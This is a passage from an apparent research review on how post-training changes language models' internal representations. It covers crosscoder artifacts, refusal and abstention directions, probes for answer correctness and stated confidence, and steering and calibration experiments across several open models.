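*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard design produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them existed in both versions. The false results came from the penalty that the design uses to keep the number of active features low, which equals each feature's activity times the sum of its two lengths.

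The penalty can reduce a weak contribution to zero. Suppose a feature with activity 1 contributes 1.0 to the chat state and 0.3 to the base state. If training minimises (*c* − *a*)² + 0.6*a* for each model, where *c* is the true contribution and *a* is the length the crosscoder assigns, the best length is *c* − 0.3. The chat direction gets a length of 0.7 and the base direction gets 0, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it at 30% of the strength.

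The penalty can also split one shared feature into two. If a shared feature has activity 1 and a length of 1 in each version, its penalty is 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together, with the same activity and length, have a penalty of 1 each. The total is the same, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

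They detected both errors by checking how well a supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's hidden states. To prevent these errors, they replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features, about 100 per token. This rule adds no penalty for small contributions, and splitting a feature uses two of the available places instead of one. Most of the remaining chat-only features passed the check.

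Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. They added features to the base model's hidden states, fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap in these probabilities over the first nine tokens of a response, while the other half closed 6%.

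Several of these features concern truth or knowledge. One was strongly active when a user wrote that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive when the user placed it in Paris. Others responded to missing information, the limits of the model's knowledge, or questions about the model's own experiences. Base models can already distinguish true from false statements, so the feature for false claims may not reflect new knowledge. The chat model may have learned to use that information after a user's message, where it helps the model decide whether to correct the user. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

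Crosscoders can also miss real differences. A shared feature helps approximate both versions of the model but takes up only one place in the feature list, so training favours shared features over features exclusive to one version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same bias, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing designs are not sensitive enough to find subtle changes from fine-tuning.

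Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, avoided the problem by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat state minus the base state. Using all its features closed 88% of the gap in behaviour, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A much smaller version with 2,304 features still closed 82%.

Counts of new features are hard to interpret even without these errors. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), instruction tuning increased the number of features tied to a single software tool in a 1B model but left it nearly unchanged in a 4B model. Counts from different autoencoders are not directly comparable, because a count depends on the autoencoder's size and training.

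The layer also matters. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested autoencoders on Dream 7B, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base version worked well on the instruction-tuned version at five layers up to layer 23, but not at layer 27, the deepest tested. If other models behave similarly, studies of middle layers will underestimate what post-training changes. Du and colleagues took Llama's truth direction from layer 12 of 32, so confidence could change in many later layers without affecting that direction.

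### Data, method and format change together

A base model and its chat version differ in training data and training method, and researchers often give them different prompt formats. A feature that responds to users' false claims could come from fine-tuning examples that correct users, from preference training that rewards corrections, or from markup that shows the model which words are the user's. Comparing the two finished versions can't show which of these produced the feature.

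The chat format may account for a large part of the difference. In Gemma, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's hidden state at these markers and the base model's hidden state everywhere else. This reproduced the chat model's behaviour at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Plain-text studies leave out the markers, so they can miss much of what changed.

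Researchers can separate the effect of the chat template from the effect of post-training without training any new models. They could give the base and chat versions the same statements, both in plain text and in the template, then compare the directions from all four combinations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did most of this for output probabilities, and extending it to hidden states would require only a few more runs.

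Separating the effects of data and training method requires new models. Xie and colleagues trained three versions of one model on the same data, one each by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training, but they measured only the outputs. Comparing the hidden states of those versions would show how much the method matters. To measure the effect of data, researchers could keep the method fixed and train two versions, one with examples of declining to answer and one without.

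## Refusal training and the representation of not knowing

Post-training teaches chat models to decline some requests because the answer could do harm, such as explaining how to pick a front door lock, and others because they have no answer, such as naming the author of a novel that doesn't exist. The replies can look the same, but *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may be able to fulfill a request it declines for safety reasons. Only the second kind of refusal can be a sign of uncertainty, and even then the hidden states may reflect a learned way of replying more than a lack of knowledge.

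### Harm-based refusal in base and chat models

Du and colleagues also computed a refusal direction as the difference of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Unlike the truth directions, the refusal directions of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B had a very low cosine similarity.

The researchers then added these directions to the models' hidden states during harmless requests and counted the replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase.

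| Model | Nothing added | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base model's direction had little effect in most of the chat models. The fine-tuned Llama was an exception, and Du and colleagues suggest that it may simply refuse more readily. That model's own direction made Meta's chat model refuse 98% of harmless requests, although different developers made the two models.

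A chat model's refusal direction can also induce refusals in its base model. Du and colleagues cite this finding from earlier work by Kissane and colleagues and did not test it themselves. It suggests that a base model can already turn a suitable hidden state into a refusal, and base Llama refused 21% of harmful requests. Post-training may mainly change which requests produce such a state.

The base model answered most of the harmful requests, so its "refusal direction", the difference between its two means, probably reflects the subject and style of the requests more than a coming refusal. Du and colleagues also gave the chat models their own templates and the base Llama a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout, and took the directions from different token positions. The results show that the direction found in the base model doesn't carry over to the chat models, but they don't show how much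 of the change comes from safety tuning.

### How much the two kinds of refusal share

Two recent studies measured how similar the directions for harm-based and knowledge-based refusal are, and their results differed widely. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports a cosine of only 0.19 in Qwen3-4B. Aaliyan (2026) also concluded that the two behaviours do not depend on the same dominant direction.

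Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts from templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" In each set, one prompt names a target that doesn't exist, another names a real but sensitive one, and the other two are controls that the model can answer and has no reason to refuse. Itai and colleagues used 64 pairs of prompts for each kind of refusal. For the knowledge pairs, they replaced a real name with an invented one, changing "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" to ask about the nonexistent *Starlight Reverie*.

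Prompt selection probably explains much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models declined the first two prompts and answered the controls, so both of their directions include whatever the hidden state contains when a model is about to refuse. Itai and colleagues did not select prompts by the model's behaviour, so their knowledge direction may partly separate invented names from real ones, whether or not the model declines. The choice of layer also matters. Son and colleagues report the layer where the cosine is highest, while the 0.19 figure compares directions from two different layers.

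Son and colleagues also describe the shared part of the two directions as dominant, because each has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line halfway between them. But for two directions of length 1 with cosine *c*, this projection is always √((1 + *c*)/2), so it adds no evidence beyond the cosine. Even a cosine of 0.19 gives a projection of 0.77.

Their transfer test is more informative. Probes trained on harm-based refusals and their controls were 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge-based set, but probes trained on the knowledge-based set were only 58% to 63% accurate on the harm-based one, where guessing gives 50%. In the last layer of the retrained Llama model they examined, the shared direction raised the scores of words like "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude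 that refusal is determined first and the reason for it is determined in the model's final layers.

A probe can therefore work well on knowledge-based refusals without detecting missing knowledge, because it may mostly have learned to predict an apology. The matched templates may even have mixed the two reasons for refusing, since a model could decline to look up an invented person's phone number partly for privacy reasons.

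### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers can start with a base model to find a signal of missing knowledge that does not depend on refusals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and excluded all other names.

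They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active at the last token of a name. To score features for unknown names, they took the share of unknown names on which each feature was active and subtracted the share of known names. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They did the reverse to score features for known names. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, one was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

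These features also affected the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, although the autoencoders came from the base model. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model said in nearly every case that it lacked the information. They could also make it decline questions about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The changes were large, at about twice the normal size of the hidden state, but the researchers used random features added at the same strength as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

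Part of the effect may come from a failure to retrieve facts. Later attention heads normally copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew it. The features had a smaller effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name. The model favoured "Yes" even for unknown names, and the features shifted the margin between "Yes" and "No" only somewhat.

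Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training reused a mechanism from pre-training. The base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the chat model learned to decline when a name was unfamiliar. But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person or thing it refers to. This mechanism would not prevent a model from saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the model recognises his name.

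### A benchmark with obscure facts

Kazei built a benchmark, ConfabQA, to study when small models refuse and when they invent an answer. It has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Another 153 are about obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 488 are about later events.

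The obscure facts are meant to separate what the model knows from how recent the question is. If every earlier question were easy and every later one too recent for the model to know, a probe could predict correctness just by detecting a recent year. Simple features of the question text predicted with 95% accuracy whether a question fell before or after the cutoff. A typical obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

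These questions also show that refusals are a poor measure of ignorance in this model. Qwen3-1.7B refused none of the 296 questions about earlier facts, although it got 156 wrong. All 147 refusals were to questions about later events, nearly all of which mention a year. The model seems to have learned to decline questions that sound recent, rather than all questions it can't answer.

An automated check of the reference answers to 400 questions about later events flagged 22 questions as having a wrong answer or a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous. These problems can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, but they can't cause an attempted answer to be counted as a refusal.

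### Refusal or invention

Kazei next trained probes to predict, from the last prompt token, whether a model would refuse or invent an answer, excluding questions the model got right. As with correctness, the baseline was the best predictor that used only the prompt.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 89.4% accurate, 7.4 percentage points above the best prompt-only predictor (82.0%). The gap grew to 9.6 points when Kazei used only questions about later events, so the probe was not just detecting dates. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap on the full set was 16.3 points.

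For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's lead was only 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test folds. Llama refused 475 of the 487 later questions it failed to answer correctly, so a recent year in the prompt was almost enough to predict the outcome, and the hidden states added little. A probe for Llama's refusals beat the best prompt-only predictor by 18 points on PopQA and 25 points on TriviaQA.

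For Qwen, the size of the probe's lead over a predictor based on question wording depends on what counts as a refusal. Qwen's own grading counted as a refusal a reply that there was no US Treasury Secretary as of January 2025, which is a false claim rather than an admission of ignorance. The stricter grader with web access reclassified 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. With its labels, the probe's lead fell from 7.7 points to 3.9.

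In Qwen, the probe largely detects the first word of the reply. Refusals nearly always began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", including Chinese equivalents.

Kazei did not compare the probe with the model's own probabilities for the first token, but the published samples allow a rough estimate. All 30 refusals sampled from Qwen began with a typical refusal word, as did 3 of the 30 wrong answers. If these rates held for all 549 questions in the comparison, a rule based on the first word alone would be about 93% accurate, better than the probe. The hidden states contain more information than the prompt-only predictors captured, but in Qwen they may add nothing beyond what the output already provides. In Gemma, only 53% of sampled refusals began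 with one of the listed words, so the first word would be a weaker guide.

### An opening is not a complete refusal

Kazei then added the refusal direction to Qwen's hidden state once, at the last prompt token, and let the model write the rest of its reply normally. The table shows the results for 30 questions the model had originally answered incorrectly and 30 it had answered correctly. The size of the added vector is given relative to the typical length of the hidden state.

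| Size of push | Wrong: opens like a refusal | Wrong: complete refusal | Right: opens like a refusal | Right: still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 10% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% | 63% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 53% |

The largest push made every reply open like a refusal, but only 30% of the originally wrong answers became complete refusals. For example, the model had named the wrong director when asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director. When the model was forced to open with a refusal, it also still gave about half of its right answers.

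Kazei got much the same effect in a simpler experiment by making "As" the first word of the reply without changing any hidden state. This turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals, which can't be distinguished from 30% with only 30 questions. The direction seems to select the opening of the reply, and ordinary text generation produces the rest. Pushing the hidden states in the opposite direction turned most refusals into made-up answers instead of right ones, so the refusals were not replacing correct answers that the model would otherwise have given.

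Other methods found different directions. One feature from *Qwen-Scope* was at 81° to the probe's direction, but a smaller push along it also made wrong answers open like refusals. Kazei found no comparable feature for invented answers. The features most active before invented answers concerned topics and phrasing, which suggests that inventing an answer is simply what happens when this model tries to answer without knowing the fact.

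Gemma 2 2B completed more of its refusals, reaching 87%, but only with a push about six times as long as its hidden state. When the push was no longer than the hidden state, it produced complete refusals for 30% to 40% of wrong answers, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. The Llama test had only 12 invented answers, too few for a firm conclusion.

### When refusals count as wrong answers

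If refusals count as wrong answers, a probe that detects only refusals can appear to detect errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and a probe gives the following scores, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be right.

| Type of reply | Number | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 | 0.9 |
| Invented answer | 20 | 0.9 |
| Refusal | 40 | 0.1 |

The probe doesn't distinguish right answers from invented ones. But if refusals count as wrong, it classifies 80 of the 100 replies correctly with a cut-off of 0.5. Its AUROC is then 0.83, because every right answer scores higher than every refusal and the same as every invented answer. Without the refusals, its AUROC is 0.5.

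Three-way grading avoids the problem by labelling each reply as right, wrong or a refusal. Researchers can then train one probe to separate right from wrong answers among the questions the model attempted, and another to separate refusals from wrong answers. They need to exclude refusals from both the training and test data for the first probe. Otherwise, the probe may learn a direction that detects refusals, because a refusal such as "As of my knowledge cutoff" is easier to predict than a mistake.

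Ferrando and colleagues excluded refusals before looking for features that predicted errors in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, which can't come from detecting refusals because every remaining reply was an attempted answer. The feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

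Kazei measured how much refusals can inflate a result. Llama 3.2 3B refused 63% of the PopQA questions. With refusals counted as wrong, the model's correctness probe beat the best prompt-only predictor by 24.9 points. When Kazei removed the refusals and retrained the probe, the lead fell to 20.8 points. About a sixth of the original lead therefore came from refusals, and the rest came from questions Llama tried to answer. Qwen3-1.7B refused only 1.7% of the same questions, so removing its refusals made almost no difference.

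Removing refusals also means that models may be scored on different questions. If a model declines whenever a name is unfamiliar, mostly familiar names remain in its test, whereas nearly every question remains if it guesses instead. Two models' scores on attempted questions are therefore comparable only if researchers also report refusal rates or restrict the comparison to questions both models attempted. If a test includes sensitive topics, graders should also label harm-based refusals separately, since a model may decline those questions whether or not it knows the answer.

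## Experiments that alter the signal a probe has found

Excluding refusals makes it clearer what a probe has detected, but the result is still a correlation between hidden states and correct answers. To find out whether the signal affects what a model does, researchers have to change the signal, either by altering hidden states while the model runs, as Kazei did to push Qwen towards refusal, or by retraining the model.

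### Readable signals with no effect

A probe can read a signal at a token where changing that signal does not affect the model's output. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the model's own answer and asked it to state its confidence as a phrase. They then added a confidence direction to the hidden state at one token at a time. This raised or lowered the stated confidence at the line break just after the answer, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, and at the colon just before the rating, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token after the line break, although probes could read both confidence and correctness there.

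Steering can't show that the model normally uses the line break's hidden state, so Kumaran and colleagues also replaced that state or blocked attention to it. Replacing it with an average state partly disrupted the ratings. Copying the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same. With a shorter prompt, they also stopped the colon from attending to certain earlier tokens. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, but blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21%. The model apparently forms an estimate as soon as the answer ends and retrieves it later. There must be other routes too, since most ratings didn't change, and blocking attention to the line break made no difference with the longer original prompt.

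The same problem arises when researchers choose where to steer. *COMPASS* (2026) warns that choosing attention heads by probe accuracy may select heads that have no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), removing directions that predicted a concept but did not influence the output improved median steering by 29% and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

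### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's chance of being right and the confidence it states lie along the same direction. They studied the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They prompted each model only to answer questions, and trained a linear probe to predict the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. Separately, they prompted it only to state its confidence from 0 to 100, and trained a second probe to predict that number. For the base version of Qwen2.5, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 in every layer.

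Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state a calibrated confidence but fails to use it. The low cosine is weak evidence for this, because Ying and colleagues found ordinary cosines near zero between probes that ranked examples almost identically. A comparison of ten-dimensional sets of directions partly addresses this objection, since the two sets were about as far apart as random ones even after the researchers discarded the directions along which hidden states vary least.

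The relationship also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means, the cosine reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt. It fell to −0.63 when a single prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem.

To steer stated confidence, researchers asked each question with each of 11 instructions, which encouraged different levels of confidence. To control for difficulty, they subtracted the mean hidden state of the low-confidence replies from that of the high-confidence replies separately for each question. They then averaged the differences over questions to get a single direction. Adding this direction raised the base Llama's average confidence on maths problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%.

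Directions from the base models also worked on the chat models, as Du and colleagues found for truth directions. The table shows average stated confidence. A strength of 0.75 means the added vector is three quarters as long as a typical hidden state.

| Chat model | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | None | +0.25 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 39% | 86% | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39% | 76% | 87% | 88% | 90% | 99% |
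| Mistral 7B | 38% | 47% | 50% | 63% | 81% | 90% |

Small downward pushes had little effect on Llama's and Qwen's confidence, but a large one lowered it. Miao and Ungar suggest that overconfident chat models still contain an accurate signal but fail to read it out. That may be true, but this experiment changed only the direction for stated confidence. It shows that the chat models' later layers still respond to that direction, but not what happened to the direction for accuracy.

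To calibrate the model, the researchers use the accuracy probe to predict its chance of solving a problem, then apply the steering strength that produces that level of confidence on average. They steer in a separate run where the model states only its confidence, because steering it while it also solved the problem made its answers worse. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for the base Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

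These improvements are large, but most of the gain comes from the probe, which learned from graded answers and sets the target for each question. Anyone able to steer the model could report the probe's prediction directly, and the published comparison does not include that option. An earlier paper by Ji, Yu and colleagues, *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, also found that a single direction controls how uncertain a model sounds, and that this is only moderately correlated with the model's semantic uncertainty.

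### Control without proof of normal use

According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), steering identifies a way to control the output. The claim that a model represents a concept is stronger, because it implies an internal variable that the model's own computation uses.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They added vectors to the model's hidden state to change a confidence signal. The model abstained less when they raised the signal and more when they lowered it. The vectors were at most 6% as long as the hidden state, so they are unlikely to have changed the model's behavior just by disrupting it. But the researchers found the vectors' direction by contrasting questions on which the model strongly preferred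 an answer to abstaining with questions on which it preferred one only weakly. The direction may therefore represent a preference for answering rather than confidence, which would make the effect on abstention almost automatic. Confidence measured earlier, when abstaining was not an option, also predicted which questions the model would skip. This correlation supports the interpretation that the model uses confidence to decide whether to abstain, but it doesn't establish causation.

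Steering a model along truth directions has a weak effect on which answer it recalls. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the natural logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. A right answer that had been 3 times as likely as the wrong one would become 3.15 times as likely with the specific directions and 2.80 times as likely with the general one.

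The gains were smallest where the model had favoured the wrong answer, so steering mostly strengthened answers that were already right. The general direction may have done harm because its training data included sycophantic lies, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. Du and colleagues got much larger effects in the same model when it labelled statements TRUE or FALSE. A truth direction may matter more for judging a statement than for recalling a fact, though the two studies also steered in different layers and at different strengths.

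### Where a P(IK) estimate comes from

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that produce a probe's signal. They trained probes to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the last layer at the end of the question. Their eight models were base and chat versions from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

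They ran each question three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they replaced the initial vectors for the subject's name with zeros, so the model couldn't tell whom or what the question was about. The third was the same as the second, except that they restored the normal hidden state at one layer and token. If the answer and the P(IK) estimate depend on the same places, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

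(*m*_restored − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_normal − *m*_corrupted) = (*p*_restored − *p*_corrupted) / (*p*_normal − *p*_corrupted),

where *m* is the probability of the right answer's first token and *p* is the probe's output. Suppose that removing the name lowers *m* from 0.8 to 0.2 and *p* from 0.9 to 0.3. A restoration that brings *p* back to 0.6 has recovered half of the loss, so it should bring *m* back to 0.5.

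This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance for most questions. Teplica and colleagues also switched off one attention or feed-forward step at a time and compared the resulting change in accuracy with the change in the probe's output. The two changes were more closely related than expected by chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median share of variance explained was only 33%.

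The results support the paper's conclusion that largely the same parts of the network produce the answer and the uncertainty estimate. However, some overlap is almost inevitable, because the probe reads the same last-layer state that produces the answer and both need information about the subject. The experiment traces the signal to its sources but does not show that the model uses P(IK) for anything. The first test also excluded questions on which the right answer had a probability of 5% or less, which removed the confident errors. For some of those errors, the probe's estimate seemed to come by the same route as the model's wrong answer.

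### An error signal that did not repair errors

If a model's hidden states show that its reasoning has gone wrong, changing those states might correct the reasoning. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For Qwen2.5 3B, a probe at the end of the reasoning predicted errors on new problems with an AUROC of 0.95. The researchers then tried four ways of using the signal. The baseline in the second row of the table is picking an attempt at random.

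| Method | 3B, without | 3B, with | 7B, without | 7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the error direction, strongest setting | 53% | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| Choosing among 12 attempts by probe score | 56% | 62% | 72% | 70% |
| Retrying and letting the probe choose | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Blending in half of a correct attempt's states | 65% | 0% | 33% | 7% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their experiments show that none of these methods is a reliable repair, but they don't establish that the signal has no causal role. Using the probe to choose among attempts doesn't alter any hidden states. It also requires the probe to rank attempts at the same problem, which is harder than telling hard problems from easy ones. Within a problem, the probe's average scores for right and wrong attempts were 0.55 standard deviations apart for the 3B model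 and 0.63 for the 7B model. If the scores follow bell curves, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.67. Taking the most common answer worked better than choosing by probe score, with 75% accuracy for both models.

Blending is an even less specific test, because hidden states from another attempt also contain that attempt's words and intermediate results. Mixing them in can garble the output whether or not the error signal matters. Removing only the error direction tests the claim more directly, and the results were mixed. On problems that the 7B model sometimes solved, subtracting the direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two more correct answers.

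### Training a model to state what a probe predicts

The second kind of experiment changes the model's weights. Users of a commercial interface can't run a probe, so Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used probes to produce training data. They trained the probes on trivia questions, using hidden states from the reasoning models Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B at the last token before the answer. On new trivia questions, Qwen's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.178, compared with 0.015 for the probe.

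They then sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's score, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged. In one response, Qwen had wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, and its stated confidence was changed from 85% to 66%. A second model filtered out responses whose wording no longer matched the new confidence. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The table gives average ECE on three question sets not used in training.

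| Confidence in the training data | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.542 | 0.634 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.522 | not reported |
| Share of sampled answers that were right | 0.227 | 0.251 |
| Probe score for the response | 0.113 | 0.140 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.099 | 0.089 |

Fine-tuning on the same kind of data without new confidence values did very little (second row). Training on probe scores also worked better than training on the share of right answers, although that share estimated more accurately how often the model would answer correctly. Xi and colleagues suggest that a probe score is easier to learn because it depends only on the model's hidden state, while the measured share also includes variation that the hidden state doesn't predict. In support of this, combining the probe's ranking with values from the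 measured shares still gave an ECE of 0.145 for Qwen.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to state a number that behaves like a probe's output. The model may compute that number differently from the probe, for instance from how obscure the question sounds. The trained model also has the probe's weaknesses. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe's average score was 0.67, and training did not fix these confident misconceptions.

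*Making LLMs Say What They Know* describes a similar method, called probe-targeted fine-tuning, in eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models nearly always stated close to maximum confidence. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, training recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Where the figure is above 100%, the trained model outperformed the probe that supplied its targets, so it can't simply have copied the probe. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, but only when the researchers read the probabilities of the confidence tokens.

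This study also patched hidden states at the token where the model states its confidence. The patch had the expected effect in both directions and left 83% of answers unchanged. Patching in the middle of the question did no better than chance. These results are some evidence that training repaired the link between information the model already had and the confidence it states, though they don't identify the components involved.

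Transfer between tasks is another way to test for an existing signal. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between answering a question and delegating it, without using confidence scores. The training carried over to stated confidence, which suggests that both tasks draw on the same information. Interventions on the relevant directions changed stated confidence but largely preserved answer accuracy.

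### Making a model uncertain on purpose

When a strong model answers nearly every available question correctly, changing the model can also produce the errors a probe needs. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) simulated this situation with 1,000 easy questions that their chat models answered with over 90% accuracy.

The researchers made each model worse through either unlearning, which trains the model to give a lower probability to answers it knows, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention layers without retraining. They trained a probe on the damaged model's hidden states and answers, then applied it to the original model on hard questions. The table shows results on science and mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using the hidden state after the answer.

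| Model | Probe trained on | Brier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original model | 0.423 | 0.741 | 0.455 |
| | Unlearning | 0.281 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| | Dropout | 0.219 | 0.708 | 0.100 |
| Phi-4 14B | Original model | 0.265 | 0.683 | 0.261 |
| | Unlearning | 0.206 | 0.719 | 0.144 |
| | Dropout | 0.206 | 0.655 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Original model | 0.387 | 0.732 | 0.406 |
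| | Unlearning | 0.269 | 0.676 | 0.176 |
| | Dropout | 0.301 | 0.694 | 0.274 |

Across two benchmarks and two token positions, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons and unlearning improved it in 10. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is mostly in calibration. AUROC fell in half of the dropout comparisons and two thirds of the unlearning comparisons.

Much of the benefit may come from lower confidence scores overall. Llama got 36.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so a constant forecast of 0.366 would have a Brier score of 0.232, close to the dropout probe's 0.219. However, making that forecast requires graded hard questions, and the method is meant for cases where none exist. On an easy benchmark, where high confidence was justified, dropout raised ECE from 0.054 to 0.199 for Llama and from 0.008 to 0.181 for Phi-4.

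Lower scores can't be the whole explanation, because some other ways of making the models fail helped less (dropout in later layers) or not at all (training the probe on ambiguous or unanswerable questions). The damaged models' hidden states therefore seem to resemble those of real uncertainty closely enough to correct a probe's scale, but there is little evidence that they help it distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

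## Whether results hold for other models

Most of the experiments so far used between one and a dozen open-weight models, nearly all of them small. When researchers write that a result generalises across models, they can mean any of four things:

- A method works again. A new probe, trained on another model's hidden states, also predicts correctness.
- A pattern appears again. For example, probes beat output probabilities by a similar amount in several models.
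- A trained probe works again. Weights fitted to one model's hidden states also give good predictions from another's.
- A finding extends to larger models, or to closed ones whose hidden states outsiders can't record.

Most studies show only that a method also works on another model. This is weak evidence that the two models have much in common, since one model's probe may detect recall of a fact while the other's detects how questions are worded.

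A pattern that recurs across models is more informative, but a closely related one may not recur. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 chat models from seven families a definition and asked for the word. When a model failed to produce a word in 21 attempts, they tested whether it could pick the word out of four options. Every model recognised more of these words than it missed. The models could also reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue, but they differed widely in how often they did. Gemma 3 27B gave this reply for 4 of the 1,503 English definitions and Mistral 7B for 1,468.

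### Mapping one model's hidden states to another's

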